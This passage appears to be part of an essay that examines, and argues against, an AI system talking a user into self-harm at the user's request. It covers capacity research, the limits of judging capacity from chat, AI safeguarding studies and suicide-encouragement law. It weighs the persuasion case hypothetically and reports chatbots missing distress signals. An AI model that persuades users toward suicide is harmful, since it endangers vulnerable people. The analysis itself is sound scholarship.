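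On the evidential version, someone who asks for help resisting an urge to self-harm and someone who asks to be talked into it could have exactly the same abilities, but the two requests call for different evidence of capacity. It is reasonable to help the person who wants to resist without first checking their capacity, because little is lost if they turn out to lack it. Anyone who relied on the other person's capacity as a reason to persuade them would need very strong evidence of that capacity, particularly if the persuasion was toward suicide.

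### Clinical studies of depressed and suicidal patients

The figure clinicians quote most often comes from the MacArthur study, a large American project on patients' ability to consent to treatment. In 1995 Grisso and Appelbaum reported on interviews with 92 people in hospital with major depression, which scored their understanding, appreciation and reasoning. Twenty-two (23.9%, often rounded to 25%) were impaired in at least one of these, and 11 of them had impaired appreciation. About three-quarters of the patients showed no impairment in any of the three, although they were ill enough to be in hospital.

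Later studies reached very different figures, partly because they measured different things. In a London psychiatric hospital, clinicians used a structured interview to assess 67 patients with depression and found that 31% lacked capacity to decide about treatment (95% confidence interval 20% to 44%). In a study of 35 depressed inpatients, between 2.9% and 20% counted as impaired, depending on the cut-off, while a physician using clinical experience judged that only one of them lacked capacity.

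Hindmarch and colleagues conclude in their review that depression can impair capacity, especially when it is severe, and that most evidence of impairment concerns appreciation. But the case studies support this more strongly than the test scores do. Forty severely depressed patients referred for electroconvulsive therapy scored well on appreciation overall, and none scored below the middle of the scale. In a separate group of 96 patients referred for the same treatment, physicians judged that 21.9% could not consent.

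Part of the explanation may be how the test defines appreciation. In the standard interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, the concept comes from American court cases about patients who refused antipsychotic drugs, some of whom had delusions or did not believe they were ill. Depressed people often know they are ill. Research on the London patients found that this insight was a good indicator of capacity in schizophrenia but a poor one in depression. A user who says "I know I'm depressed" therefore shows some self-knowledge, but the statement is weak evidence that they have capacity.

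The London research also found that depressed patients were more likely than patients with schizophrenia to have regained capacity after a month in hospital. The comparison included only 16 patients with depression, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the finding suggests that a depressed person who lacks capacity may regain it with time and treatment.

Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues (2023), in *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients*, used the same interview with 60 depressed inpatients in the south of France, 33 of whom had attempted suicide at some time in their lives. The patients who had made an attempt had lower median scores on all four abilities:

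| Ability | Highest possible score | Past suicide attempt | No past attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 6 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Appreciation | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Reasoning | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Expressing a choice | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The patients who had attempted suicide were also more depressed. After adjusting for depression, Olié and colleagues still found that a past attempt was associated with lower scores for appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice, though the result for understanding was no longer clear. Across the whole sample, 60% scored below the cut-off for understanding, 53% for reasoning and 30% for appreciation. This doesn't fit the review's conclusion that depression mainly impairs appreciation.

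Despite its title, the study compared patients by whether they had ever attempted suicide, not by whether they were suicidal at the time. It was small, and the same psychiatrist assessed both the patients' histories and their capacity, so knowing about an attempt could have influenced the scores. Olié and colleagues also suggest that the interview could have prevented euthanasia for some psychiatric patients in the Netherlands. Their data can't support this, because the study examined decisions about treatment and no participant was asking to die.

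The same limit applies to the other studies, which tested whether people could consent to treatment or research. Gareth Owen, a psychiatrist who worked on several of them, warns in King's College London's *Should Assisted Dying be considered a "treatment"?* (2026) that deciding about treatment is not the same as deciding to end one's life. A doctor can list the facts relevant to a treatment and check whether the patient understands them, but there is no agreed list of what a person must understand to choose death. Owen and his colleagues looked at assisted dying in 32 jurisdictions, including two that had only proposed laws, and found that just four framed it as a decision to end one's own life. So even where the law requires capacity for an assisted death, it may be unclear which decision the doctor is assessing.

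These percentages also do not apply to people who write to an AI system, most of whom are not in hospital. *Psychosocial Predictors of Healthcare Decision-Making Capacity in Older Adults*, a study of cognitively healthy people, found that depressive symptoms were associated with lower capacity only among the few participants whose symptoms were clinically elevated, so ordinary low mood may have little effect. But a person who asks to be talked into suicide is not typical of people outside hospital, and researchers have not measured the capacity of people who make that request.

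### Capacity in place of predicted risk

Many mental health laws allow doctors to detain people who seem likely to harm themselves. The Australian psychiatrists Matthew Large and Christopher Ryan propose using capacity as the test instead. Doctors could then force help on a suicidal person who lacked capacity, but would have to respect the refusal of a person who had it, however high the risk seemed.

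Their case begins with evidence that experts predict suicide poorly. Large, Ryan and colleagues combined 37 studies that had sorted psychiatric patients into risk groups. Over an average of about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. The difference is real, but about 95% of the high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and a further analysis found that 44% of the patients who did had not been in the high-risk group. Detaining people by risk category would therefore confine many who would not have died by suicide and miss nearly half of those who would.

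Callaghan and colleagues, who include Ryan, add an argument from equality. They compare two British cases from 2012. In one, the Supreme Court held that a hospital should have prevented the suicide of a 24-year-old voluntary patient with depression, if necessary by keeping her there against her will. In the other, the High Court allowed a man in his fifties, severely disabled by a stroke, to argue that the law should let a doctor help him die. Many people feel that others should have stopped the young woman and should respect the man's wish. Callaghan and colleagues suspect that this reflects a tendency to equate mental illness with incapacity, along with shifting intuitions about which lives are worth preserving. They want both people assessed in the same way, on whether they can make the decision with proper support.

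This is a strong argument against detaining people because of a diagnosis or a risk score. Borecky, Thomsen and Dubov reach a similar conclusion in *Reweighing the Ethical Tradeoffs in the Involuntary Hospitalization of Suicidal Patients* (2019), partly because they find too little evidence that forced hospitalization prevents suicide.

Teismann and colleagues agree that prediction fails, but point out that capacity is also hard to assess in suicidal people. A serious crisis often brings hopelessness, extreme psychological pain and tunnel vision, in which a person can see only one way out, and these may impair the ability to decide. If they usually do, the rule would permit far more coercion than its supporters expect, but if assessors overlook them, it could leave people alone in a crisis. Large and Ryan also assume that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to override a person's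 decision. Teismann and colleagues call this a value judgment, which evidence about prediction can't establish.

Teismann and colleagues would first talk with the person about what led to the crisis and what they need, and would assess capacity only if that conversation shows that the person may be unable to decide. This order seems better because many people accept help once someone has listened to them, and then nobody needs to judge whether they had the capacity to refuse it.

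Large and Ryan's proposal, like Michael Cholbi's objections to imposed suicide prevention, is about forcing help on people, so it does not support step 5. A doctor who respects a capable patient's refusal to stay in hospital can still disagree with the patient, offer other help and arrange to see them the next day.

### When despair looks understandable

Several psychiatrists interviewed by Kane and colleagues had struggled with patients whose despair seemed to make sense. For instance, an older patient with chronic kidney disease might want to stop dialysis. Sadness is to be expected because the illness has made life worse, but depression may also be preventing the patient from valuing what remains. One psychiatrist recalled colleagues disagreeing about whether a patient was depressed or had made a decision that anyone with such an illness would make.

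Appelbaum and Loren Roth noticed this difficulty in 1982. They thought depression was the hardest cause of treatment refusal to recognize, because it looks like "just the way I would think if it happened to me". Clinicians may therefore sympathize with a patient instead of assessing them. Hindmarch and colleagues cite the case of John Smith, who had severe depression and treatable respiratory failure. He refused treatment and died, and no one had tried to treat his depression.

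The psychiatrists asked how long the patient had felt this way, whether the feeling might respond to treatment, and whether thoughts of suicide had affected everything else. Some also asked themselves how they would see life in the patient's position. This question is risky because a psychiatrist who would hate to depend on dialysis may too readily find a patient's despair reasonable. One interviewee warned colleagues that it is easy to start from one's own perspective.

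In emergencies, some psychiatrists postpone the question of capacity. One said that when patients who had just tried to end their lives refused treatment, he first tried to understand what had happened and how he could help, and considered capacity only if they still refused. Another concluded that a patient who had called for help herself did not want to die and wanted someone to look after her. An assessor who had begun by testing the four abilities might have recorded a valid refusal.

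### Two errors

A wish to die does not by itself prove that a person lacks capacity. If it did, no one could have the capacity to choose death, and there would be no point in assessing anyone who wanted to die. Some of the Swedish psychiatrists interviewed for *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry* came close to treating it as proof. They took medically imprudent decisions as a sign of incapacity only in psychiatric patients, and tended to regard anyone who qualified for involuntary treatment as incapable, although Swedish law does not link the two.

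An alarming choice can still be a good reason to examine a person's capacity more closely. Kane and colleagues describe an elderly man who refused painkillers on religious grounds, which made staff wonder whether he was psychotic. The psychiatrist learned that he had been devout all his life and asked a priest to visit him. The priest thought the refusal was consistent with the man's faith, and the psychiatrist concluded that the man had capacity.

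Inferring capacity from fluent reasons is just as mistaken. Another patient in the same study gave political reasons for his hunger strike. Over several meetings, the psychiatrist found that the man's account of persecution came from a delusional disorder. His capacity improved with treatment, and he ended the strike. Other patients had brain damage that impaired their planning and self-control but left their speech intact. They could "talk a good game" in a short interview, and only evidence of how they managed in daily life revealed the impairment. In *A pragmatic and ethical guide for addressing life‐sustaining treatments*, Aliyev, Vokoun and Lukas (2025) similarly warn hospital doctors that suicidal patients who are alert and oriented may still have seriously impaired capacity.

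Assessors can also be too suspicious of a good account. The psychiatrist George Szmukler, quoted in *Mental capacity and borderline personality disorder*, suggests that when capacity could be argued either way, a patient's explanation may be adequate even if the clinician would have preferred a different one. This helps guard against endless testing, provided that "adequate" means the person can apply the facts to their own life and respond to evidence, not just speak well.

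A user may therefore have capacity despite asking to be talked into self-harm, or lack it despite defending the request articulately. Persuasion would make a lack of capacity harder to recognise, because someone who later judged the user by how well they explained themselves might only be hearing the AI system's fluent arguments repeated.

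## How far a conversation can show capacity

Step 4 of the argument requires that the user has capacity, and an AI system that acted on the argument would have to establish this from a conversation. Psychiatrists also judge capacity mainly by talking to people, but they usually have much more information than the words alone, and they still often disagree.

### What a chat leaves out

A psychiatrist on a hospital ward knows who the patient is and how old he is. She can read his notes, notice slurred speech or a smell of alcohol, and hear whether "I'm fine" sounds true. She can ask his sister whether he has always talked this way, and she can come back the next morning. An AI system reading typed messages may be unable to do any of this, or to confirm that the user is an adult or the same person who wrote yesterday.

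Distance alone is not the main difficulty. *Accuracy of telepsychiatric assessment of new routine outpatient referrals* reports that remote and face-to-face assessments agreed with a kappa of about 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two psychiatrists agreed with each other about equally well. But psychiatrists carried out the remote assessments, and the patients had been referred.

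Research at the Maudsley Hospital in London gives a better idea of what is lost when capacity is judged from text. Two researchers separately interviewed the same 55 newly admitted psychiatric patients about their treatment and agreed about capacity in 91% of cases (kappa 0.82). A panel of senior clinicians then judged capacity from transcripts alone, and their agreement with the interviewer averaged a kappa of 0.60. For a second set of interviews, they also had a summary of about 200 words on the patient's history and reason for admission, and agreement rose to 0.84. Practice on the first set may explain some of the improvement. Even the transcripts alone recorded structured interviews by trained researchers, whereas an ordinary chat contains whatever the user chose to type.

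Text shows some of the four abilities better than others. Understanding is the easiest to check, because the system can ask users to explain something in their own words, though they might paste in someone else's. A written record is also good evidence of whether a person keeps expressing the same choice.

Reasoning is only partly visible in a conversation. A reader can follow the steps of an argument without knowing whether its premises are true. The hunger striker described by Kane and colleagues, for example, gave political reasons that turned out to rest on a delusion. Appreciation is even harder to judge. A man who writes that depression usually lifts but that his never will may think this because he is depressed, or because ten years of treatment have failed. He could use the same words in either case, and only facts about his life would show the difference.

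A chat can provide stronger evidence against capacity than for it. If a user repeatedly fails to follow a simple explanation, that is a reason to doubt their capacity, though the cause may turn out to be a language barrier. A lucid message is much weaker evidence that the user has capacity.

### What longer conversations and memory add

A system that remembers earlier conversations could provide something like a history and a second meeting. Saved messages might show that a user has wanted to die for months, or that three weeks ago he was happily planning a holiday.

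Early impressions can mislead. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) describes a test in which AI models read Chinese group chats, starting with 30% of each dialogue and then seeing progressively more. They were poor at recognizing suicide attempts, the highest-risk category, until they had seen most of the conversation. People may write differently in a private chat, but the result is a reason to distrust a judgment made after two or three messages.

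More text helps only if the system uses it. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, worked with three mental health support workers on nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each scenario, a user asked for help with everyday tasks and gave the same five signs of distress either in one message or spread over 21 turns. When the signs came together, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 responded well by the support workers' standard in 26% to 59% of conversations, but when the signs were spread out, they did so in only 3% to 6%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 68% to 97% in the first case to 59% to 87% in the second. An earlier study, *Reasoning Is Not All You Need* (Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues, 2025), tested OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on simulated patients and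 also found that models did worse in longer conversations.

A long record still omits whatever the user never mentions. Teismann and colleagues report that about 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not tell anyone. Some may be more open with a machine. In an experiment that Peart and colleagues cite, people who believed their interviewer was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves. But someone who wants a system to find them capable has a reason to leave out anything that would count against them.

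Memory also creates a problem. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), an ethical framework for AI systems that seem human, warns that long use can lead people to stop working out their own reasons and stop consulting anyone who might disagree. It concludes that "surface consent" is not evidence of autonomy. If a user has talked with a system every night for a year, an assessor could struggle to tell which of the user's reasons were originally their own.

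### How often trained assessors disagree

The two Maudsley researchers agreed closely with each other, but their agreement with the staff caring for the patients averaged only 0.51. Most disputes among the senior clinicians were about reasoning and appreciation. Some thought a passing moment of insight showed that a patient could appreciate his situation, while others thought any significant wavering meant that he could not. Clinicians with these views would also disagree about whether an ambivalent user had capacity.

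Agreement can be much lower. Five experienced psychiatrists watched 555 recorded interviews with people who had Alzheimer's disease and judged whether those people could decide whether to take part in research. Agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.64 between pairs of psychiatrists and was 0.40 to 0.45 across the whole group. They had all seen the same recordings, so the differences came from the psychiatrists, some of whom were stricter than others.

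Even standardized tests of capacity require someone to choose a cut-off, and that choice affects how many people fall short. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* reports that 84% of patients fell short on at least one ability when the cut-offs were based on healthy people's scores, compared with 62% when experts set them.

Doctors can also miss incapacity in patients they see every day. Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, studied 195 patients on a medical ward in Lausanne, Switzerland. Of these, 38 were unconscious or had severe cognitive impairment. A psychiatrist judged that another 14 lacked capacity, but experienced ward clinicians recognized only eight of them.

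All these assessments concerned treatment or research. Psychiatrists seem even less confident when a patient wants to die. In a 1990s survey of Oregon psychiatrists, only 6% were very confident that they could tell from a single consultation whether a mental disorder was impairing the judgment of someone who had requested assisted suicide, and about half were not at all confident.

### AI systems as assessors

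Recent AI systems perform well on some parts of capacity assessment, especially when specialists have already gathered the facts. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on summaries of 234 Turkish court cases and compared their answers with those of medical boards. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, matched the board in 86.3% of cases, and kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.73 across the three.

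Those figures are less impressive than they look, because the boards recommended full guardianship in 65.8% of cases, so a model that always recommended it would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The models did worst on a borderline category for people who ask for guardianship because of old age, disability or illness, getting only 29.6% of these cases right and usually recommending full guardianship instead. The models did not interview anyone. They worked from summaries that did not say whether the person had asked for a guardian, and this omission may account for some of the errors.

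*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers. The clinicians watched videos of an actor playing patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia, while the models read the transcripts. Both groups rated each of 100 symptoms as present, absent or impossible to assess. Pairs of clinicians gave the same answer 65.4% of the time. Measured against an expert panel, the clinicians' average accuracy was 0.68, while the best models reached 0.72.

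Nine of the symptoms, such as restlessness, depend on observation. GPT-5.1, which had only the transcript, marked these as impossible to assess 63% of the time, while individual clinicians, who had the video, rarely did. Marking them this way was appropriate, but a system that had to certify capacity would need the missing information, and a more careful reading of the text would not provide it.

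AI systems can also conduct the interview. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026), AI interviewers questioned 101 adult volunteers by text in Persian. Two psychologists read the transcripts and decided whether each one supported a diagnosis. A system that kept notes and consulted expert guidance matched their judgments in 79.6% of cases, compared with 65.4% for a simpler version. The psychologists never met the volunteers, so they could have missed anything important that the interviewer failed to ask about. They also raised concerns about how the better system had handled a crisis in two of its 49 interviews.

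None of this research tested whether an AI system can judge a person's capacity to decide about suicide. Detecting suicide risk is a different task, since a person's level of risk doesn't establish whether they have capacity. AI systems are inconsistent at detecting risk. In another study that Peart and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thinking but to only 51.9% of implicit ones.

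AI may be more reliable at checking how another system behaves. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, asked clinicians to rate chatbots' safety in 90 simulated conversations with users, some of them suicidal. On a measure of agreement similar to kappa, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and an AI judge scored 0.81 with their consensus. But they were judging the chatbots' replies, which were fully visible in the text, unlike a user's state of mind.

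### Nitschke's proposal

Philip Nitschke, an Australian physician who campaigns for a right to die, wants AI to take over assessing capacity for assisted suicide. He told Theo Farrant of Euronews that a person would talk with an avatar, which would decide whether they had capacity. A pass would last 24 hours, after which the person would have to retake the test.

Nitschke argues that psychiatrists are inconsistent and bring their own preconceptions. He says he has seen one patient visit three psychiatrists and get "four different answers". The agreement figures partly support him, as does a 1997 survey of American forensic psychiatrists. In that survey, respondents who thought assisted suicide was never acceptable wanted stricter standards of capacity and were more likely to say that a mood disorder should automatically disqualify a patient.

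An avatar would not necessarily judge better. When Aydogan and colleagues repeated their test a month later, the models gave the same answers 94% to 97% of the time, including many of the same wrong ones. That consistency is still fairer in one respect, because what happens to a patient no longer depends on who is on duty.

Nitschke says early versions of the software work, but no one has independently validated it. He acknowledges that he doesn't know whether it is as good as a psychiatrist or free of bias, and for now he hopes to use it alongside psychiatric reviews. Validation would be difficult. Researchers would normally compare the avatar's assessments with those of experts, but Nitschke argues that the experts are unreliable. Researchers also could not check whether people later regretted their choices, because those who passed the assessment and died could not be interviewed.

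Even a well-validated avatar would not help step 5 much, because Nitschke has in mind people who have already decided to die.

### What the errors would cost

An invented example shows how much the judge's accuracy matters. Suppose 1,000 adults ask an AI system to talk them into self-harm, 250 of them lack capacity, and a judge correctly assesses 80% of each group.

| | Judge passes them | Judge fails them | Total |
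|---|---|---|---|
| Have capacity | 600 | 150 | 750 |
| Lack capacity | 50 | 200 | 250 |

The judge passes 650 people, of whom 50, or about 7.7%, lack capacity. Suppose the system persuades everyone who passes. Let *B* be the average benefit of persuading someone who has capacity, and *H* the average harm of persuading someone who lacks it. Persuasion is worth it only if 600*B* is greater than 50*H*, so *H* must be less than 12 times *B*.

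The limit depends on how many people lack capacity and how accurate the judge is. If half of the 1,000 lacked capacity, the same judge would pass 400 people with capacity and 100 without, and *H* would have to be less than four times *B*. A judge as accurate as the Lausanne ward clinicians, who recognized 57.1% of the patients without capacity and 96.5% of those with it, would pass about 107 of the original 250 people without capacity, making the limit just under seven. A judge who was right 95% of the time about each group would raise it to 57. Nobody knows what share of real requests come from people without capacity, so the actual limit is unknown.

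The calculation also makes the hard-to-defend assumption that correctly agreeing to a request brings some benefit. Persuasion changes the outcome only for people who would not otherwise have harmed themselves. The 600 can make the decision themselves, and some of them would decide against self-harm. The system would benefit these people only if talking them out of that decision left them better off. Those who would have chosen self-harm anyway gain, at most, a quicker end to their indecision.

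People may benefit simply from getting what they asked for, but that benefit is small beside the loss of a life. If the benefit, *B*, is zero, the policy can't be justified, however small the harm. Even a perfect judge of capacity would only ensure that everyone the system persuaded had capacity.

Assisted suicide is different in this respect. *Assessment of decision-making capacity in patients requesting assisted suicide* notes that terminally ill patients may avoid great suffering and lose little life by dying sooner. Wrongly refusing them could therefore do them great harm, and the paper warns against setting the threshold for capacity unreasonably high. Unlike the undecided user, these patients have already decided and need help that others control.

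### Rehearsing the test, and what testing does to people

If passing a capacity test unlocked persuasion, some users would learn how to pass. A user can learn to write "I know this might pass" without believing it, though rehearsing might improve their understanding of the facts about suicidal crises. People could share answers that had worked or have another AI system write them, and those who failed could presumably try again the next day. An AI assessor could vary the questions, but without relatives or records to consult, it would have little to check the answers against.

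People who want to pass a capacity test have a reason to hide their doubts about self-harm. If they are ambivalent, those doubts may be the most useful thing to talk about.

Talking about suicide is not in itself harmful. Teismann and colleagues say that many suicidal patients want to discuss their thoughts in detail with someone. They cite an initial study in which suicidal thoughts fell more after a narrative interview, where people describe in their own words how a crisis came about, than after a standardized risk assessment. A capacity test isn't a risk assessment, but in both, the examiner is trying to reach a judgment about the person.

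The verdict could also do harm. A person who fails may feel dismissed, and a person who passes may take the result as confirmation that self-harm is a reasonable choice, which capacity does not imply. A system that stopped after a failed test would also leave people alone. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found a similar problem in one model, OLMo-2-32b, which invited users who had disclosed suicide risk to continue the conversation only 14% of the time, and less often as the conversation went on. A psychiatrist named Peteet told Psychiatric News that even where assisted death is legal, psychiatrists should attend to patients' existential pain as well as assess their capacity.

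### One judgment and a rule for millions

A developer that lets its system persuade everyone it judges capable is choosing an error rate, whereas a friend who misjudges someone's capacity makes one mistake. At the rates in the invented example, the system would persuade 50,000 people who lacked capacity for every million requests. The developer would know this in advance, though not which people they would be.

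An AI system's errors in judging capacity would also be less independent than those of human assessors. A second psychiatrist may catch what the first missed because their blind spots differ. Copies of the same model largely share blind spots, so wording that misled the model in one conversation could mislead it in thousands.

An AI system could judge each user individually, as a good doctor judges each patient, but it would still be applying a rule: "persuade anyone who seems capable." The developer is responsible for the results of that rule across all users.

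A large provider can also require stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm. Teismann and colleagues quote a calculation about a nearly perfect suicide screening test that correctly identifies 99% of the people who will die by suicide and 99% of those who will not. If everyone in the United States took it, only 1.3% of the people it flagged would die by suicide, because suicide is rare. That error rate is too high to justify detaining people, but not too high to justify asking them how they are, because asking someone who is not at risk does little harm.

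### Whether this treats capable adults as suspects

Some adults are certainly able to decide for themselves, and this caution could seem insulting to them. Yager, Ganzini and colleagues (2018) write in *Working With Decisionally Capable Patients* that patients with advanced medical illnesses who are determined to die can often deliberate rationally, even if they have a psychiatric diagnosis. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) reports that some people with cognitive impairments were dissatisfied that AI systems had told them to check with others when they felt able to decide for themselves.

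The charge is a good objection to testing people's capacity. In the invented example, the judge wrongly fails 150 adults who have capacity, three times as many people as it wrongly passes. But a system would need to test capacity only if it persuaded some people and refused others. A system that declines to persuade anyone toward self-harm treats a calm, clear-headed user the same way as a drunk, desperate one, so its refusal doesn't imply that either of them lacks capacity.

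The charge is also fair against a system that extends its doubts about a user's capacity for one decision to unrelated decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI systems, classifies users by vulnerability, which it defines as "compromised capacity for full autonomy". Its description of a user with no vulnerability includes a stable life and adequate support. This classification may be useful for studying patterns across many conversations, but it covers much more than a lack of decisional capacity. A man who has just lost his job and has no one to talk to can still decide whether to take an antidepressant or sell his car. He would have good reason to complain if a system withheld ordinary information about either, or kept telling him to ask someone else.

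## How the law treats encouragement that was asked for

English law does not excuse people for encouraging a suicide at the other person's request, although one might expect it to if such requests made it permissible to persuade an adult toward self-harm. American states disagree about whether encouraging suicide is a crime, but two of the best-known American cases did not depend on whether the person who died had asked for encouragement.

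### The English offences

The Suicide Act 1961 decriminalised suicide in England and Wales, but section 2 makes it a crime to do something that is capable of encouraging or assisting another person's suicide or attempted suicide and is intended to do so. Nobody has to die or attempt suicide for the offence to be committed, and the offender need not know who the other person is. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison.

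Section 2 contains no exception for cases where the victim asked for encouragement. (Prosecutors use "victim" for the person who dies or attempts suicide, though they admit that not everyone would choose the word.) Anyone who performs the fatal act commits murder or manslaughter, even if the victim expressly wished it.

The victim's wishes matter later, when prosecutors who have enough evidence decide whether prosecuting is in the public interest. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Policy for Prosecutors in Respect of Cases of Encouraging or Assisting Suicide* (2010), a prosecution is more likely if the victim lacked capacity, had not reached a "voluntary, clear, settled and informed decision", or had not sought the encouragement or assistance on their own initiative. It is less likely if the victim had reached such a decision, or if the suspect acted wholly from compassion, tried to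 dissuade the victim, or reluctantly gave in to the victim's determined wish to die.

A request can therefore remove one reason to prosecute, but it is not on the list of reasons against prosecuting. Under the policy, the absence of a factor on one list does not necessarily count as a factor on the other. Suppose a woman who is undecided about suicide asks a friend to talk her into it, and he does. She sought the encouragement herself, but she had not made a settled decision, and he supplied the determination she lacked. For someone who did this as a business, encouraging several people who did not know each other and taking payment from them would be two more factors in favour of prosecution.

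One practical reason not to make a request a complete defence is that the suspect may be the only person left who can describe what the victim wanted. If it were one, someone who had bullied a partner into suicide could claim that the partner had asked for encouragement. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to look for independent confirmation and to disregard a factor if they doubt the suspect's account of it. This concern is weaker when the encouragement comes from an AI system, because the chat log would record the request, though it would also record any later hesitation.

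Section 184 of the Online Safety Act 2023, in force since January 2024, created a similar offence of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm. In England and Wales, self-harm is "serious" if it amounts to grievous bodily harm, and several lesser injuries can together reach that threshold. The maximum sentence is five years. Putting pressure on someone counts as encouraging them, and again there is no exception for a person who was asked to encourage or assist.

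Parliament has since passed the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which will repeal section 184 and extend the offence from communications to any kind of act. The new version has no exception for requests either, and it was still not in force in late August 2026. In the meantime, the government has made encouraging serious self-harm a priority offence for online services. Ofcom now groups it with encouraging suicide as a single kind of illegal harm, according to its *New priority offences* (2026).

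All these offences require intention, which protects many people who talk about self-harm for good reasons. In the House of Lords (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026), Lord Addington passed on charities' fears that the new offence might cover the advice they give. The minister, Baroness Levitt, replied that a defendant must intend to encourage or assist serious self-harm, and that the government knew of no case where prosecutors had struggled to distinguish the existing offence from therapeutic support. The same requirement protects a friend who talks a climber into a dangerous route, because the friend does not intend the climber to be hurt.

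Intention also makes the offences hard to apply to AI. A chatbot is not a legal person and so cannot commit a crime, and a developer's staff may foresee that their system will sometimes encourage self-harm without intending that it do so. A company that deliberately offered to persuade willing adults toward suicide would be in a much worse legal position, because encouragement would be the purpose of the service. Section 184 exempts internet providers from being treated as the senders of messages that pass through their services, but that exemption fits an email provider better than a chatbot company, whose own system writes the message.

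### Minnesota: assisting and encouraging

William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota man, posed online as a suicidal young nurse. He answered posts on suicide websites by a 32-year-old man in England and a 19-year-old woman in Canada. He won their trust, encouraged them to end their lives and falsely told them that he would die too. Both died by suicide. A trial court convicted him under a state law against intentionally advising, encouraging or assisting another person in taking their own life.

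The Supreme Court of Minnesota reversed the convictions in *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert–Dinkel* (2014). It kept the ban on assisting suicide but struck down the bans on advising and encouraging it because they violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Prosecutors had relied on established exceptions for speech integral to a crime and for incitement to break the law, but the court held that neither applied because suicide was not a crime in any of the places involved. It also rejected an exception for fraud because Melchert-Dinkel's lies had gained him nothing of material value.

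The state could still restrict protected speech if it had a compelling reason and the restriction was narrow. Preserving life was a compelling reason, and the court thought the ban on assisting was narrow enough. The court read "assist" to mean giving a particular person what they need to end their life, which can include instructions. A ban on encouragement was too broad because it could cover general conversations about suicide and opinions on a matter of public concern.

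Both victims had asked online for advice about ending their lives, but not for anyone to persuade them. The court did not treat their requests as a defence to assisting suicide. The man was still ambivalent. In his last message, four days before he died, he wrote that he kept hoping things might change.

The case went back to the trial court, which found that Melchert-Dinkel had assisted the man's suicide, and an appeals court upheld the conviction. Minnesota's Court of Appeals (2016) also upheld an organization's conviction for assisting a suicide and rejected its argument that the remaining ban violated the First Amendment.

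The 2014 decision means that Minnesota cannot punish someone under this law just for encouraging an adult's suicide. It gives defenders of requested persuasion no support for step 2, because it protects speakers from government punishment for their opinions and does not rest on the listener's consent. It would protect a speaker equally if the listener had begged them to stop. The judges also made clear that they disapproved of Melchert-Dinkel's conduct, referring to its "depravity".

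### Massachusetts: pressure after a change of mind

Massachusetts had no specific law against encouraging suicide, so prosecutors charged Michelle Carter with manslaughter after her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, died by suicide in 2014. Carter was 17, and Roy was 18 and had depression. She first urged him to get professional help, but later pressed him to end his life and reproached him for delaying. During the attempt he changed his mind and got himself out of danger. The trial judge found that Carter then told him by phone to go back, knowing how frightened and doubtful he was, and that she did nothing to save him after he went back.

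The judge convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter, which in Massachusetts means causing a death through wanton or reckless conduct. The state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019). The United States Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *Carter v. Massachusetts* (2020).

Roy's own wishes mattered in deciding who had caused his death. The judge thought Carter's pressure in the two weeks before was already wanton or reckless but had not caused the death. He described Roy's own research and preparations as a chain of "self-causation", which Roy broke when he stopped the attempt. Carter was guilty because she then overpowered his will.

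This gives a person's own wish more weight than English law does, since in England someone can be guilty of encouragement that had no effect. But the judge gave weight to Roy's wish to die only while he was acting on it. Nothing in the opinion suggests that Roy had asked Carter to pressure him, so the court did not decide what difference a request would have made. By the same reasoning, though, a request made at the start of the evening would have done little to help Carter once Roy had backed out.

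The Massachusetts court also rejected Carter's free speech defence. Minnesota's law had punished encouragement whether or not it had any effect, but Carter's crime was causing a death, and the court held that she was liable even though she had used words to do it. It added that the case was not about a doctor, relative or friend discussing the end of life with a mature, terminally ill adult, or about general discussions of suicide.

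### Assisted dying

Assisted dying laws are the strongest legal counterexample to the view that a request changes nothing. Under these laws, a doctor may help a patient to die because the patient asked, and the same help without a request would be a serious crime. A defender of requested encouragement can reasonably ask why a request that permits this help would not also permit mere words.

Parliament recently considered such a law for England and Wales. An earlier bill ran out of time after peers tabled hundreds of amendments (Macdonald, 2026, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*). The Labour MP Lauren Edwards introduced the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill in June 2026, but MPs rejected it at its second reading that September (Bone, 2026, *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*). The vote was 286 to 270, according to *British Parliament Defeats Bill to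 Legalize Assisted Suicide* (2026) by Right to Life UK, which opposes assisted dying. The health law professor Alexandra Mullock thinks the debate is far from over (2026, *Assisted dying's journey through Parliament comes to a halt*). Section 2 still applies to someone who helps a dying relative.

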